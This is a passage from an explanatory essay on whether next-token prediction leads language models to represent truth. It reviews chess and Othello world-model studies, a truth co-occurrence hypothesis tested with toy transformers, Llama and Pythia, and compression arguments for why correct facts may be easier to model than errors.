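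Zhang and colleagues prove that at a temperature of 1, a model that reproduces the average of its experts can't outperform the best of them if the experts are equally represented in every position. They also found that low temperature improved play mainly through large gains in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. The failure of the 1500 model also fits the voting account, because in common positions the moves in its training data varied less than those of the weaker groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random noise added, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this method works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

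The vote can work without any representation of which move is right. A symmetric model that had only stored each player's habits would improve in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on games with mistakes need not repeat them, but it doesn't show that the model treats those mistakes as departures from good play. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

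In text, the vote should remove careless mistakes and scattered guesses but keep popular misconceptions, like those in *TruthfulQA*. It also happens only after the model has inferred who is writing. If the context clearly indicates that the writer is a flat-Earther, sampling at low temperature produces the most typical flat-Earth claim.

### How complete are these world models?

Recent studies differ on how much of the board these models represent and use. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, each both from scratch and from its pretrained weights. They found that the models learned similar representations of the board and concluded that the evidence for a world model was stronger than before. With the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models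 had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between about 3% and 6%. A second move should only roughly double the errors, so the models seem to have had trouble building on their own first move. Language pretraining often made performance worse.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested what pre-trained models carry over to a new task. The researchers fine-tuned models on small artificial datasets in which the right answer depended only on the state of the board. A model that relies on the board state should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position and distinguish between different positions. The Othello models instead tended to generalise according to which next moves were legal. Different boards can allow the same moves, and training a model to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish those boards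 at that point in the game. The researchers also trained a model that predicted planetary orbits well, but after they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, played against 24 chess models to try to induce illegal moves. Their strongest opponent always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to a single illegal reply. All the models could be made to play illegal moves, even those trained on the largest datasets, which made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. One model was trained on next-token prediction with the same Lichess games that Karvonen used. The strongest opponent induced an illegal move from it in nearly 40% of games that began with moves from the training data, and in 86%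 of games that began with 60 random moves. A model can therefore follow the rules almost perfectly in familiar games without having learned them in general.

Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the board that a probe decodes and the move that the model makes. They attacked the models with moves chosen to mislead the board probe. When models trained for next-token prediction on the large datasets then made illegal moves, more than 80% of those moves were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded, so the models were not using correct information that the probe could read.

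This seems to contradict Karvonen's success in deleting pieces, but the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. When Karvonen edited a single middle layer of his smaller model, 85.5% of its moves were legal on the changed board, compared with 42.5% when he edited only the last layer, which was about the same as with no edit. The board may affect the choice of move in the middle layers and remain readable in later layers, where it no longer affects the choice. This is only a possible explanation, because the models also differed in other ways.

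### Why text is different

Every game in the training data follows the rules, even when the players are weak. A model that loses track of the board will soon give probability to illegal moves, which raises its loss whether it is predicting a beginner or a master. Ordinary text doesn't force a model to track the facts in this way, because a flat-Earth essay can contradict astronomy in every paragraph and still be normal text. The closest equivalent to the rules of chess is an observation that both sides have to explain, such as a ship's hull disappearing over the horizon before its masts. But a writer can leave out such an observation, whereas every chess move has to be legal in the current position.

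The position also follows entirely from the moves that the model has just read. But to represent the Earth's true shape while reading a flat-Earther's essay, the model would have to retrieve a fact that it had learned from other documents and stored in its parameters. The board experiments show that next-token prediction can lead a model to represent a hidden state that the context determines, which is different from keeping a stored fact active when the context contradicts it.

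## How a signal for truth can arise from next-word prediction

When a text contradicts a fact the model has stored, training will encourage the model to keep that fact active only if this improves its predictions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way it could do so. Their *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* is that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. If so, checking whether one claim is true helps the model predict the next, as in the moon-landing example.

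The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues has a similar consequence, but it requires truthful speakers to share recognisable features. Ravfogel and colleagues built a setting without such features, where a model can detect a false claim only by comparing it with a fact it has stored.

### What a model gains by tracking one hidden bit

Each training example consists of four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are the attributes given for them. For instance, $x$ could stand for "the capital of France", $y$ for "Paris", $x'$ for "Churchill's nationality" and $y'$ for "British". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, the program that generates the data picks both at random from the set of all attributes, $A$. A hidden bit $T$ records which case occurred. This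 is the same mixture over speakers as before, with one speaker who is always right and one who always guesses.

Suppose that a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores $T$ when it predicts $y'$. Its best strategy is to give the correct attribute a probability of $\rho + (1-\rho)/|A|$ and every other attribute $(1-\rho)/|A|$. If there are many attributes, its average loss in bits is close to

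$$-\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2 \frac{1-\rho}{|A|} = H_2(\rho) + (1-\rho)\log_2 |A|$$

where $H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$ is the *binary entropy*, which measures the uncertainty about a single yes-or-no question. A model that knows $T$ has no loss on true examples, because it can predict $g(x')$ with certainty. On false examples it can only guess, at a cost of $\log_2 |A|$ bits. Its average loss is therefore $(1-\rho)\log_2 |A|$, and knowing $T$ saves $H_2(\rho)$ bits.

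| Share of true examples, $\rho$ | Bits saved per prediction of $y'$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |

When falsehoods are rare, most of the reduction in loss from using $T$ comes from the false examples. With 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, a model that does not use $T$ has a loss of 15.6 bits on a typical false example, because it puts almost all its probability on the correct attribute. Using $T$ reduces that loss to 9 bits.

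A model can almost always infer $T$ from the first pair, because a random attribute is rarely the correct one. But to identify "Rome" as an error, it must have stored the capital of France. Stored facts are therefore useful even in false examples, where they don't directly help to predict the next attribute. As a result, training favors recalling a fact even when the text contradicts it.

### From a recalled fact to a linear signal

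To find out how a network might compute $T$, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small, single-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's *attention* mechanism lets each position take in information from earlier positions. The researchers fixed it so that each position took an equally weighted average over everything up to that point, with a learned matrix determining what each token contributed. A *normalization* step then rescaled the resulting vector to a fixed length, where length is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries.

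Take the claim that the capital of France is Rome. The trained network processes it roughly as follows:

1. The subject contributes the attribute that the network expects, "Paris", with a plus sign, and itself, "capital of France", with a minus sign.
2. The attribute contributes the subject it belongs to, "capital of Italy", with a plus sign, and itself, "Rome", with a minus sign.
3. Attention combines the contributions. All four terms remain, because none of them match. If the claim had been that the capital is Paris, "Paris" would have appeared once with each sign, and so would "capital of France", so the terms would have cancelled.
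4. The vector is therefore longer after a false claim than after a true one, and normalization shrinks it more.

In symbols, the combined contribution is

$$\zeta(x,y) = \left(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\right) + \left(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\right)$$

where $e$ stands for the vectors that represent input tokens, $u$ for those that represent possible outputs, $g^{-1}(y)$ for the subject to which $y$ belongs, and the four coefficients are positive. The squared length of $\zeta$ is larger for a false pair than for a true one by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$.

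Suppose that all four coefficients equal 1. At the attribute's position, the network also adds one vector for the current token and one for the position, each of length 1. The squared length is then 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false pair, because averaging over two positions halves each of the four leftover terms, and their squares add 4 × ¼ = 1. Normalization divides by √2 for the true pair and √3 for the false pair, so the entry that marks the position falls from 1 to 0.71 after a true claim and to 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe on this entry alone can separate the two.

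Without normalization, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. Each pair's vector would be the sum of one part that depends on the subject and one that depends on the attribute. The vectors for the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome would therefore have the same sum as those for the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. A linear probe's scores for the two true pairs would then add up to the same total as its scores for the two false pairs, so it couldn't score both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

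The same mechanism adjusts the network's confidence. When the network predicts Churchill's nationality, the average still includes what is left of the first pair. Little is left after a true pair, so normalization magnifies the score for "British" and sharpens the prediction, whereas after a false pair more is left, the score shrinks and the prediction is flatter. In an idealised version of the circuit, the leftover "Paris" ties with "British" for the highest score. The flatter prediction reflects only lower confidence in the correct attribute, not a prediction of what a mistaken speaker would say next.

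### Two phases of training

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer networks in which every parameter could change, including those that control attention, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a $\rho$ of 0.99. The networks memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 examples. They gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even when the first pair was false, so they were not yet using $T$. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, about 10,000 of them false. At around the same time, the networks began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false first pair.

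The delay makes sense because a network can't check a claim against facts it hasn't learned, and because the signal lowers the prediction loss by only 0.08 bits when the share of true examples, $\rho$, is 0.99. The signal appeared later at higher values of $\rho$, but it still appeared at 0.999.

With attention fixed, the circuit formed even when every training example was true, and it could then distinguish true examples from false ones although it had never seen a false one. In the more realistic setting where attention was trainable, the truth signal appeared only if the training data included some falsehoods. With purely true data, the first pair did not help predict the second, so the network learned to attend only to the current subject.

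In the fully trained networks, as in the idealised circuit, a subject and its correct attribute had roughly opposite vectors along the main direction of variation, so they cancelled when averaged. Probes also worked only after normalization. They worked much better at the second subject, where the signal is needed for prediction, than at the first attribute. With 512 facts, the average probe had an *AUC* of 0.91 at the second subject and 0.57 at the first attribute. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe can therefore miss a truth signal if it is applied at the wrong token. The smallest networks, with 32 numbers per position, developed no signal at either token.

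### Tests on natural language

Ravfogel and colleagues then replaced the artificial tokens with sentences from *CounterFact*, a collection of simple factual statements about, for example, where someone was born or what language they speak. They trained small transformers from scratch on pairs of sentences that were either both true or both false, creating the false ones by substituting a different attribute of the same type, such as another language. These transformers had up to nine layers and included components that the toy network lacked. They also memorised the facts quickly and developed a truth signal later. By the end of training, a linear probe on the last layer separated true from false examples almost perfectly.

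This shows that the result does not depend on the toy network's simplicity, but the researchers had again built the co-occurrence into the data. They also trained each model on only one type of fact and left generalisation between types to future work. A model that can recognise wrong workplaces may not have a truth direction that also separates true from false claims about birthplaces.

The researchers tested the hypothesis on Llama-3-8B, a base model with 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. They gave it sentences about the languages that people speak and measured the probability it assigned to the correct last word. After two false sentences, the model's loss on the correct word was 1.52 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than after two true ones, so the word was about four and a half times less likely.

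The model therefore treats false sentences as a sign that the next one may be false too. It might have learned this from falsehoods that cluster in its training data, but it could also be continuing the pattern in the prompt. Since all the sentences were about people's languages, the model may be predicting only more errors of that kind. A stronger test would put false claims about languages before a question about another topic, such as capital cities.

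Linear probes separated true from false sentences with more than 95% accuracy in all of Llama's middle and late layers. In a steering test, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences, multiplied it by 3, and added it at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. The model could thus still recall the right language after a false context, but was less likely to use it.

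### Does the toy mechanism exist in a real base model?

A further test used Pythia-6.9B, a base model whose developers released copies saved during training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave each copy a factual statement to complete after a context of statements that were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the statement correctly, how accurately a linear probe classified the context as true or false, and how much higher the model's entropy was after a false context than after a true one. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible words.

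| Training step | Statements completed correctly | Probe AUC | Extra entropy after a false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The two phases are much less distinct in a real model than in the toy networks. The truth signal starts to grow while the model is still learning most of the facts, so the two rise together. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this happens because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. A model could check claims about France long before it has learned anything about rarer subjects, so a gradual rise is compatible with the idea that a model has to learn each fact before it can use it as a check. But the truth signal and factual knowledge would also rise together if both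 simply improved with the model's general ability.

In the toy model, normalization creates the truth signal, but the researchers found no evidence of this in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present the toy circuit as one possible mechanism and expect large models to use others. The circuit is best read as a proof that next-token prediction can produce a linear truth signal, rather than as a description of how base models produce one.

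### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

The argument for the signal also depends on falsehoods clustering in real documents. Ravfogel and colleagues support this with *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of events in articles, labelled by whether they happened. They kept only the events with a "certain" label, 71,274 mentions in 2,913 articles. About 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.090%. The share of certain-false events also varied 23% more between articles than chance would predict. Ravfogel and colleagues report a χ² statistic of 4,174 in the conference version of their paper, so the clustering is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence.

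Even taken at face value, this clustering is weak. If one event in an article is certain-false, the chance that another is too rises from about 2% to about 4%. At these rates, knowing one event's label would save only about 0.0003 bits in predicting another's, compared with 0.15 bits if labels within an article always agreed, as they do in the toy data. A model could combine evidence from many events, but the predictive gain would still be far smaller than in the experiments.

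A more serious problem is that the "certain-false" label records negation rather than false claims. Li and colleagues told annotators to judge each event from the text alone, and to label it certain-false if, according to the text, it certainly did not or will not happen. The guidelines mention cues such as "prevent" and "cannot". In one sentence from the dataset, a driver brakes but is unable to stop in time. The event "stop" is labelled certain-false, although nobody has said anything false. An accurate article about a failed rescue could likewise contain many certain-false events.

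The scheme also fails to pick out the falsehoods that matter for the hypothesis:

| What the article contains | Has anyone asserted a falsehood? | Label of the event |
|---|---|---|
| A correct report that something did not happen | No | Certain-false |
| The article's own mistaken report that something happened | Yes, the article's author | Certain-true |
| Someone's mistaken claim, reported as that person's view | Yes, the person | Possible |

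If an article is wrong, annotators who rely on the article alone will label its errors as true. If an article reports the opinion of a person it describes, the guidelines call for a "possible" label. For example, in an article about the bombing of a bus in the Philippines, some people claim that the bus company had refused to pay protection money, so the event "pay" counts as possibly not having happened. Ravfogel and colleagues discarded all such labels, and therefore the events most likely to come from a mistaken speaker. An article that reports a claim and then refutes it might produce a certain-false label, but nothing in the data distinguishes this from ordinary negation.

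Some of the clustering may come from the annotation rules. Under one rule, annotators who label an event as certainly not having happened should also label any event listed as a precondition for it as not having happened. This can spread the label from one event to others in the same article. Articles about cancelled plans or failed attacks would also contain more events that did not happen than most articles do, regardless of their accuracy.

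The choice of articles is another limitation. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news, but the underlying collection, introduced in *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), consists of Wikipedia articles. These have many editors and are supposed to follow reliable sources, so they are a poor place to look for authors who are repeatedly wrong.

This evidence therefore shows that reports of non-events cluster, but not whether false assertions do. The hypothesis is still plausible, since someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax probably holds other false beliefs. The entropy calculation and the toy experiments are unaffected, because they assume co-occurrence and work out its consequences. But no one has measured how much tracking truth helps a model predict real text. Doing so would require checking assertions against outside evidence and grouping them by author or document,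 preferably in text from forums and personal websites as well as encyclopedias.

### The usual attribute and random errors

In the toy data, "true" means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject. Because the errors are random, the correct attribute can be the most common one even when most examples are false. With 512 attributes and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the correct attribute follows its subject about 10% of the time, and each of the others about 0.2%. But a popular misconception can be more common than the truth. The circuit would then recall the misconception and register the correct statement as a mismatch.

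The toy network's representation is asymmetric in that it stores one set of facts and checks every example against them. The facts also remain partly available after a false claim. In the idealised circuit, the correct second attribute still has one of the two highest scores, and steering Llama made the correct word more likely after false sentences. But the experiment could hardly have produced a symmetric representation, because the false attributes are random and there is no false account to store. The networks also learned the facts first, which is uninformative because the facts were the only regularity that linked subjects to attributes.

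Mistaken people rarely choose their claims at random. Flat-Earthers, for instance, share a stock of explanations. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods follow patterns and say they used random ones for simplicity. If the false examples were coherent errors, all following one consistent rule, a network could lower its loss by storing that rule alongside the facts and using $T$ to choose between them.

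## Why correct facts might be easier to model than errors

A network that stores a false rule alongside the facts has more to store than one that keeps only the facts. The argument from simplicity starts from this cost. It holds that the shortest way to describe what many people say is to keep one account of the world and note where each person departs from it, which would be an asymmetric representation. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

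1. Each question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so people who err independently rarely give the same wrong answer.
2. True claims constrain one another because they describe the same world, and many of them share a cause.
3. Mistaken speakers are right about most things.
4. Therefore, the shortest model of what everyone says stores the facts once and adds each speaker's departures.

The complete argument appears mainly in informal online discussions, but published work contains versions of its parts. The premise about right and wrong answers underlies *self-consistency*, a technique in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is chosen. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that several lines of reasoning often lead to the correct answer, whereas mistaken ones tend to produce scattered, random errors. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) gives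 only the first half of this explanation, that valid lines of reasoning should converge if the right answer is unique. Krishnan, in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, quotes a chatbot's more general version, "success is low-dimensional", meaning that there are relatively few ways to get something right.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) gives an example of claims that share a cause. A model trained on people's observations of the sky might infer the cycles behind them and then predict astronomical events better than the observers could. A model that has learned such a cycle doesn't have to store each event separately.

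Two works on modelling other minds treat false belief as an addition to a description of the world. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) points out that if an agent can see its whole environment, an observer needs no separate record of the agent's beliefs, because they always match the world. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a programming language for modelling agents and a reduced version that lacks one grammar rule. The reduced version can still describe many situations, but not ones in which somebody believes something false. People designed both systems, so these examples show that recording only where beliefs differ from the world can work, but not that a language model would learn to do this.

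### Minimum description length

The *minimum description length* principle gives "shortest" an exact meaning. It favours the model $M$ of some data $D$ that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. Something to which the model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an answer that is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities takes 10 bits. The cross-entropy loss averages this quantity, so training to predict text reduces $L(D \mid M)$.

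Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, applies the principle to a body of text in which every problem appears with answers from a correct system of rules, $T_1$, and from an alternative, $T_2$. The total cost is

$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(\{z_i\}) + \sum_i L(a_i \mid T_{z_i})$$

where $z_i$ records which system produced the answer $a_i$. The terms are the cost of the two systems, the cost of saying which one applies each time, and the cost of the answers once that is known.

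Suppose 1,000 problems are each answered once correctly and once incorrectly, and the rules that determine every correct answer take 500 bits to encode. If the wrong answers are chosen at random from 1,024 possibilities, no rule can predict them, so each takes 10 bits to encode, or 10,000 bits in total. If they all follow one false rule that also takes 500 bits, they need no more bits than the correct answers. Krestnikov concludes that an ideal learner should favour the truth over random errors but has no basis for preferring it to an equally simple, coherent falsehood.

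Several competing false rules fall between these extremes. If each wrong answer follows one of four rules chosen at random, the learner needs two extra bits per problem to record which rule was used, or 2,000 bits in total, in addition to the rules themselves. A population with many incompatible misconceptions should be harder to describe than one with a single shared misconception. Krestnikov's experiments did not support this prediction, and he treats compression as a motivation for the work, not a mechanism he measured.

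### What a shared store saves

Suppose that a model has to reproduce what 20 speakers would say about 1,000 facts. Each fact takes 10 bits, and each speaker is wrong about 50 of them. If the model stores a separate account for every speaker, the cost is

$$20 \times 1{,}000 \times 10 = 200{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

If it stores the facts once and lists each speaker's errors, each error takes 10 bits to say which fact it concerns and 10 bits for the wrong value. The cost is then

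$$1{,}000 \times 10 + 20 \times 50 \times (10 + 10) = 30{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

The shared store saves many bits because the speakers are right about 95% of the facts, but it would still save some if they were less reliable. If each speaker is wrong about $k$ facts, the shared store takes $10{,}000 + 400k$ bits, which is less than 200,000 as long as $k$ is below 475. Even speakers who are wrong about almost half the facts therefore take fewer bits to describe as departures from a common account.

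None of the 20 speakers believes all of that common account. This fits Joshi and colleagues' assumption that no source is truthful about everything, which is why their hypothesis connects speakers through personas.

### Why the shared account need not be true

Nothing in this calculation requires the shared account to be true. For a single question, storing an answer costs 10 bits, plus 20 for every speaker who disagrees with it:

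| What the 20 speakers say | Cost if the model stores the right answer | Cost if it stores the most common error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 are right, 5 share an error | 110 bits | 310 bits |
| 5 are right, 15 share an error | 310 bits | 110 bits |
| 5 are right, 15 make different errors | 310 bits | 390 bits |

If 15 of 20 speakers share an error, the shortest description of all 20 answers stores the error and lists the 5 correct speakers as exceptions. If the 15 make different errors, the shortest description stores the correct answer, although only a quarter of the speakers give it. In both cases it stores the most common answer, much as low-temperature sampling selects the most common chess move.

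Research on voting has found the same weakness. McCoy and Prelec (2016) discuss a model in which each voter receives a signal about the state of the world and votes accordingly. The majority then favours the most widely available signal, but McCoy and Prelec point out that this signal may be wrong for real questions.

How often wrong answers coincide is an empirical question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures it, for repeated attempts by one model at the same problem, as

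$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong attempts and $n_a$ is the number that gave the wrong answer $a$. $C$ is the probability that two wrong attempts agree. If six of ten wrong attempts give the same answer and the other four all differ, $C$ is 30/90, or about 0.33. On multiple-choice tests, letting models reason before answering raised this probability by 0.121 to 0.181. The comparison is delicate because reasoning also leaves fewer problems with errors to compare, although the paper reports controlling for this. Models that can switch such reasoning on have had training beyond text prediction, so the result says little about base models, but it shows that errors produced by careful thought need not be scattered.

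People can also make the same error without copying one another. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes a method for generating lines of reasoning that could explain a student's wrong answer. In 52.6% of the cases that passed its checks, the method produced at least two distinct explanations. Agreement reached through different lines of reasoning is therefore not a reliable sign of truth.

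### Shared errors and derivable facts

The table also assumes that the model lists exceptions separately for each speaker. A model that represents personas could list them once for a whole group. If 15 speakers share the same 50 errors and the other 5 are right about everything, one bit per speaker, or 20 bits in total, is enough to record each speaker's group.

| What the model stores | Calculation | Total |
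|---|---|---|
| Two complete accounts | 2 × 10,000 + 20 | 20,020 bits |
| The facts, plus the group's 50 errors | 10,000 + 50 × 20 + 20 | 11,020 bits |
| The majority's account, plus 50 corrections | 10,000 + 50 × 20 + 20 | 11,020 bits |
| 950 agreed facts once, and both versions of the other 50 | 9,500 + 50 × 30 + 20 | 11,020 bits |

In the last row, each disputed fact takes 10 bits to identify and 20 to store its two values. The last three schemes take the same number of bits, whether they treat the errors as departures from the truth, treat the truth as a departure from the errors, or store both answers on equal terms. Simplicity therefore explains why a model should share what the speakers agree on, but it doesn't favor an asymmetric representation over a symmetric one for the points on which two coherent groups disagree.

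Facts can often be derived from one another, and this can break the tie. For example, sunset times at a thousand places can be calculated from the places' coordinates and the Earth's shape, rotation and axial tilt. Suppose that all 1,000 correct answers follow from a theory that takes 500 bits, and that the 50 errors can't be derived from anything. The true theory, the 50 errors and the membership bits then take 1,520 bits. No short theory produces an account that includes the errors, so the model would have to either list that account in full, which takes 10,000 bits, or write it as the true theory with 50 exceptions.

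The truth would then be the simpler starting point even if all 20 speakers made the same 50 errors, because the other 950 answers would still follow from the true theory. This is the most favourable case for the asymmetric hypothesis, since the model would have the means to work out facts that no speaker had stated. But it would not need to work them out, because it could predict every speaker perfectly by applying the 50 exceptions first.

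The argument's two claims therefore need different premises. We can expect a model to keep a shared account if people mostly agree. To expect that account to be true, we must also assume either that errors are scattered or that facts follow from one another more simply than errors do.

### Short false rules and long expert accounts

A false rule can be shorter than the true one. "Heavier things fall faster" is simpler than an account of gravity and air resistance, and it correctly predicts that a stone will fall faster than a feather. One of Krestnikov's false rules for algebra, $a(b+c) = ab + c$, is shorter than the correct $a(b+c) = ab + ac$.

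The usual reply is that a false rule leads to contradictions or needs exceptions once it has to fit everything else. Under the false algebraic rule $a(b+c) = ab + c$, $2(3+4)$ is 10 but $2(4+3)$ is 11, so anyone who uses it has to deny that 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3 or accept a contradiction. Someone who believes that heavier things fall faster needs an exception for two metal balls of different weights that land together. When a model has to account for all the observations, the true theory may be shorter overall because it needs fewer exceptions, even though it takes longer to state.

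This reply depends on the observations appearing in the training text, but most people who mention falling objects never describe a careful test. A mistaken person can also contradict themselves without noticing, and a model of that person doesn't have to resolve the contradiction, because it can predict both answers, 10 and 11, by applying the false rule twice. The inconsistencies a false rule produces are therefore a much smaller problem for a model of what believers say than for a model of the world.

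Experts also know more than laypeople, so their account takes more bits to store. If a layperson knows only 100 of the 1,000 facts, their knowledge takes 1,000 bits, while the expert's takes 10,000. Storing the other 900 facts would not help a model that only predicts lay writing.

But a model of all writing has to predict the experts too. Once it has stored their account, it can describe the layperson by specifying which 100 facts they know. This takes about 464 bits if those facts are a random selection, or about 10 bits if people learn facts in a fixed order, from common to obscure, because a single number is then enough. Describing the layperson as a partial expert therefore takes fewer bits than describing them separately. This reply is weaker for a small model, or for a subject on which experts wrote little of the training text. Such a model may reduce its loss more by storing popular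 beliefs and treating the occasional expert as an exception.

### Coherent fictions and mistaken experts

The claims within a novel, religion or political ideology often support one another, just as facts do, so a model that searches for a compact system of claims will find many such systems.

Fiction is the easier case because it borrows most of its content from reality. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, London is still on the Thames, trains run to timetables and people die of poison. A model can use what it knows about Victorian England and add a detective, his friend and an address. Storing fiction as a set of changes to the real world takes little extra information because stories leave so much of that world unchanged, and the same method would work equally well for a true report about an unfamiliar town.

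An ideology can have its own theory from which its claims follow. If the theory is compact, the model can store it once for all the ideology's adherents. The symmetric and asymmetric schemes are then tied again, so the model might store rival doctrines side by side. Flat-Earth belief probably falls in between, since its supporters have their own explanations but agree with everyone else about boats, beaches and telescopes.

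Coherence is therefore a poor way to identify the truth inside a model. Farquhar and colleagues expect even sophisticated searches for a model's knowledge to find "simulations" of what other entities know, because these can have the same properties as the model's own knowledge. *Three Challenges and Two Hopes for Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) lists human beliefs, political leaning and sentiment among the features that can be more prominent than truth.

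Disagreements among experts are not a serious problem for the argument, because a model can store what experts agree on and treat a disputed question like any other split between groups. Errors shared by a whole profession are a greater difficulty. The astronomers who put the Earth at the centre shared a detailed theory that predicted the positions of the planets, so their mistakes were not scattered.

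A defender of the argument can answer that texts record events as well as opinions. Newspapers may all predict that a candidate will win, but if she loses, the next day's papers report the defeat. A model that tracked only the journalists' opinions would predict those papers badly. Similarly, if the training text contained enough observations of the planets, they could favour a better theory than the astronomers'. But the model would still need the old theory to predict what the astronomers wrote, and if their books contained few raw observations, learning the better theory as well would help little. The argument therefore gives grounds to expect a model to improve on its experts only where the text contains evidence that their account explains badly.

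### Whether training finds short descriptions

Even if the shortest description stores the truth once, training may not find it. Krishnan cites Gold's theorem. In his summary, a learner who sees only positive examples of some behaviour may have no guaranteed way to identify the program that produced it. He concludes that language models infer a program that fits the data, though not necessarily the one their developers intended. Krestnikov likewise presents his analysis as a description of an idealised learner and not as a theorem about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

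One reason to doubt this is that the training loss includes only one of the two terms in the minimum description length formula. It measures how well the model predicts the text, $L(D \mid M)$, but not the length of the model itself, $L(M)$. The number of parameters is fixed in advance. For a model with billions of them, the difference between 30,000 and 200,000 bits is tiny, so it could store 20 separate accounts. The pressure to share information between accounts becomes strong only when there is much more to store than the model can hold, as there may well be when it trains on a large part of the internet.

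Sharing also helps a model learn faster, even when it has plenty of space. A model that keeps separate accounts has to see each of the 20 speakers discuss each of the 1,000 facts, or 20,000 combinations in all. If it keeps a shared account instead, it can learn a fact from one speaker and use it to predict the others, and it will be right 95% of the time about a new speaker who is as reliable as the rest. Every text that agrees with the shared entry also strengthens it, whereas an entry for one speaker improves only when that speaker writes. Gradient descent may therefore tend towards shared storage even without an explicit preference for short descriptions. The same process would strengthen a misconception that most speakers share.

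## Models trained on contradictory answers

A researcher who writes the training data can test whether models favour the truth because errors are harder to predict. Krestnikov tested this in a single-author preprint by training very small base language models from scratch on worked mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The two kinds of solution share a format and nothing indicates who wrote them, so neither style nor an inferred speaker can explain a preference. In the latest version, Krestnikov uses a new measure and withdraws claims that appear in older abstracts.

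### Random and coherent errors

The main training corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. One problem is to expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands this to 6x + 15 − 4x and arrives at 2x + 15. In the random condition, the program that generates the data replaces one step with a plausible but wrong calculation, which here leads to 2x + 11. The solution to the next problem contains an unrelated mistake.

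In the coherent condition, all incorrect solutions to the same type of problem follow one false rule. For problems like this one, the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, so the answer becomes 2x + 5. The same rule turns 5(x + 2) into 5x + 2 instead of 5x + 10.

### Why pairwise comparisons overstate the preference for truth

Earlier versions of the preprint relied on *pair accuracy*, the share of problems on which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Suppose that 50% of the training solutions to a problem are correct and that five random errors make up 10% each. A model that copies these frequencies makes the correct solution more probable than each error, so its pair accuracy is 100%. With coherent errors, there is only one wrong solution, which also gets 50%, so pair accuracy is at chance. Pair accuracy would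 therefore differ sharply between the two conditions even if the model only copied the training frequencies in both.

The latest version compares the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c) + \sum_{w \in W} p(w)}$$

where $c$ is the correct solution and $W$ is the set of wrong solutions that the program could have generated for the problem. The copying model now scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%, in both conditions. A model that gave the correct solution 30% and each of the five errors 14% would still win every pairwise comparison, but its share would be only 30%.

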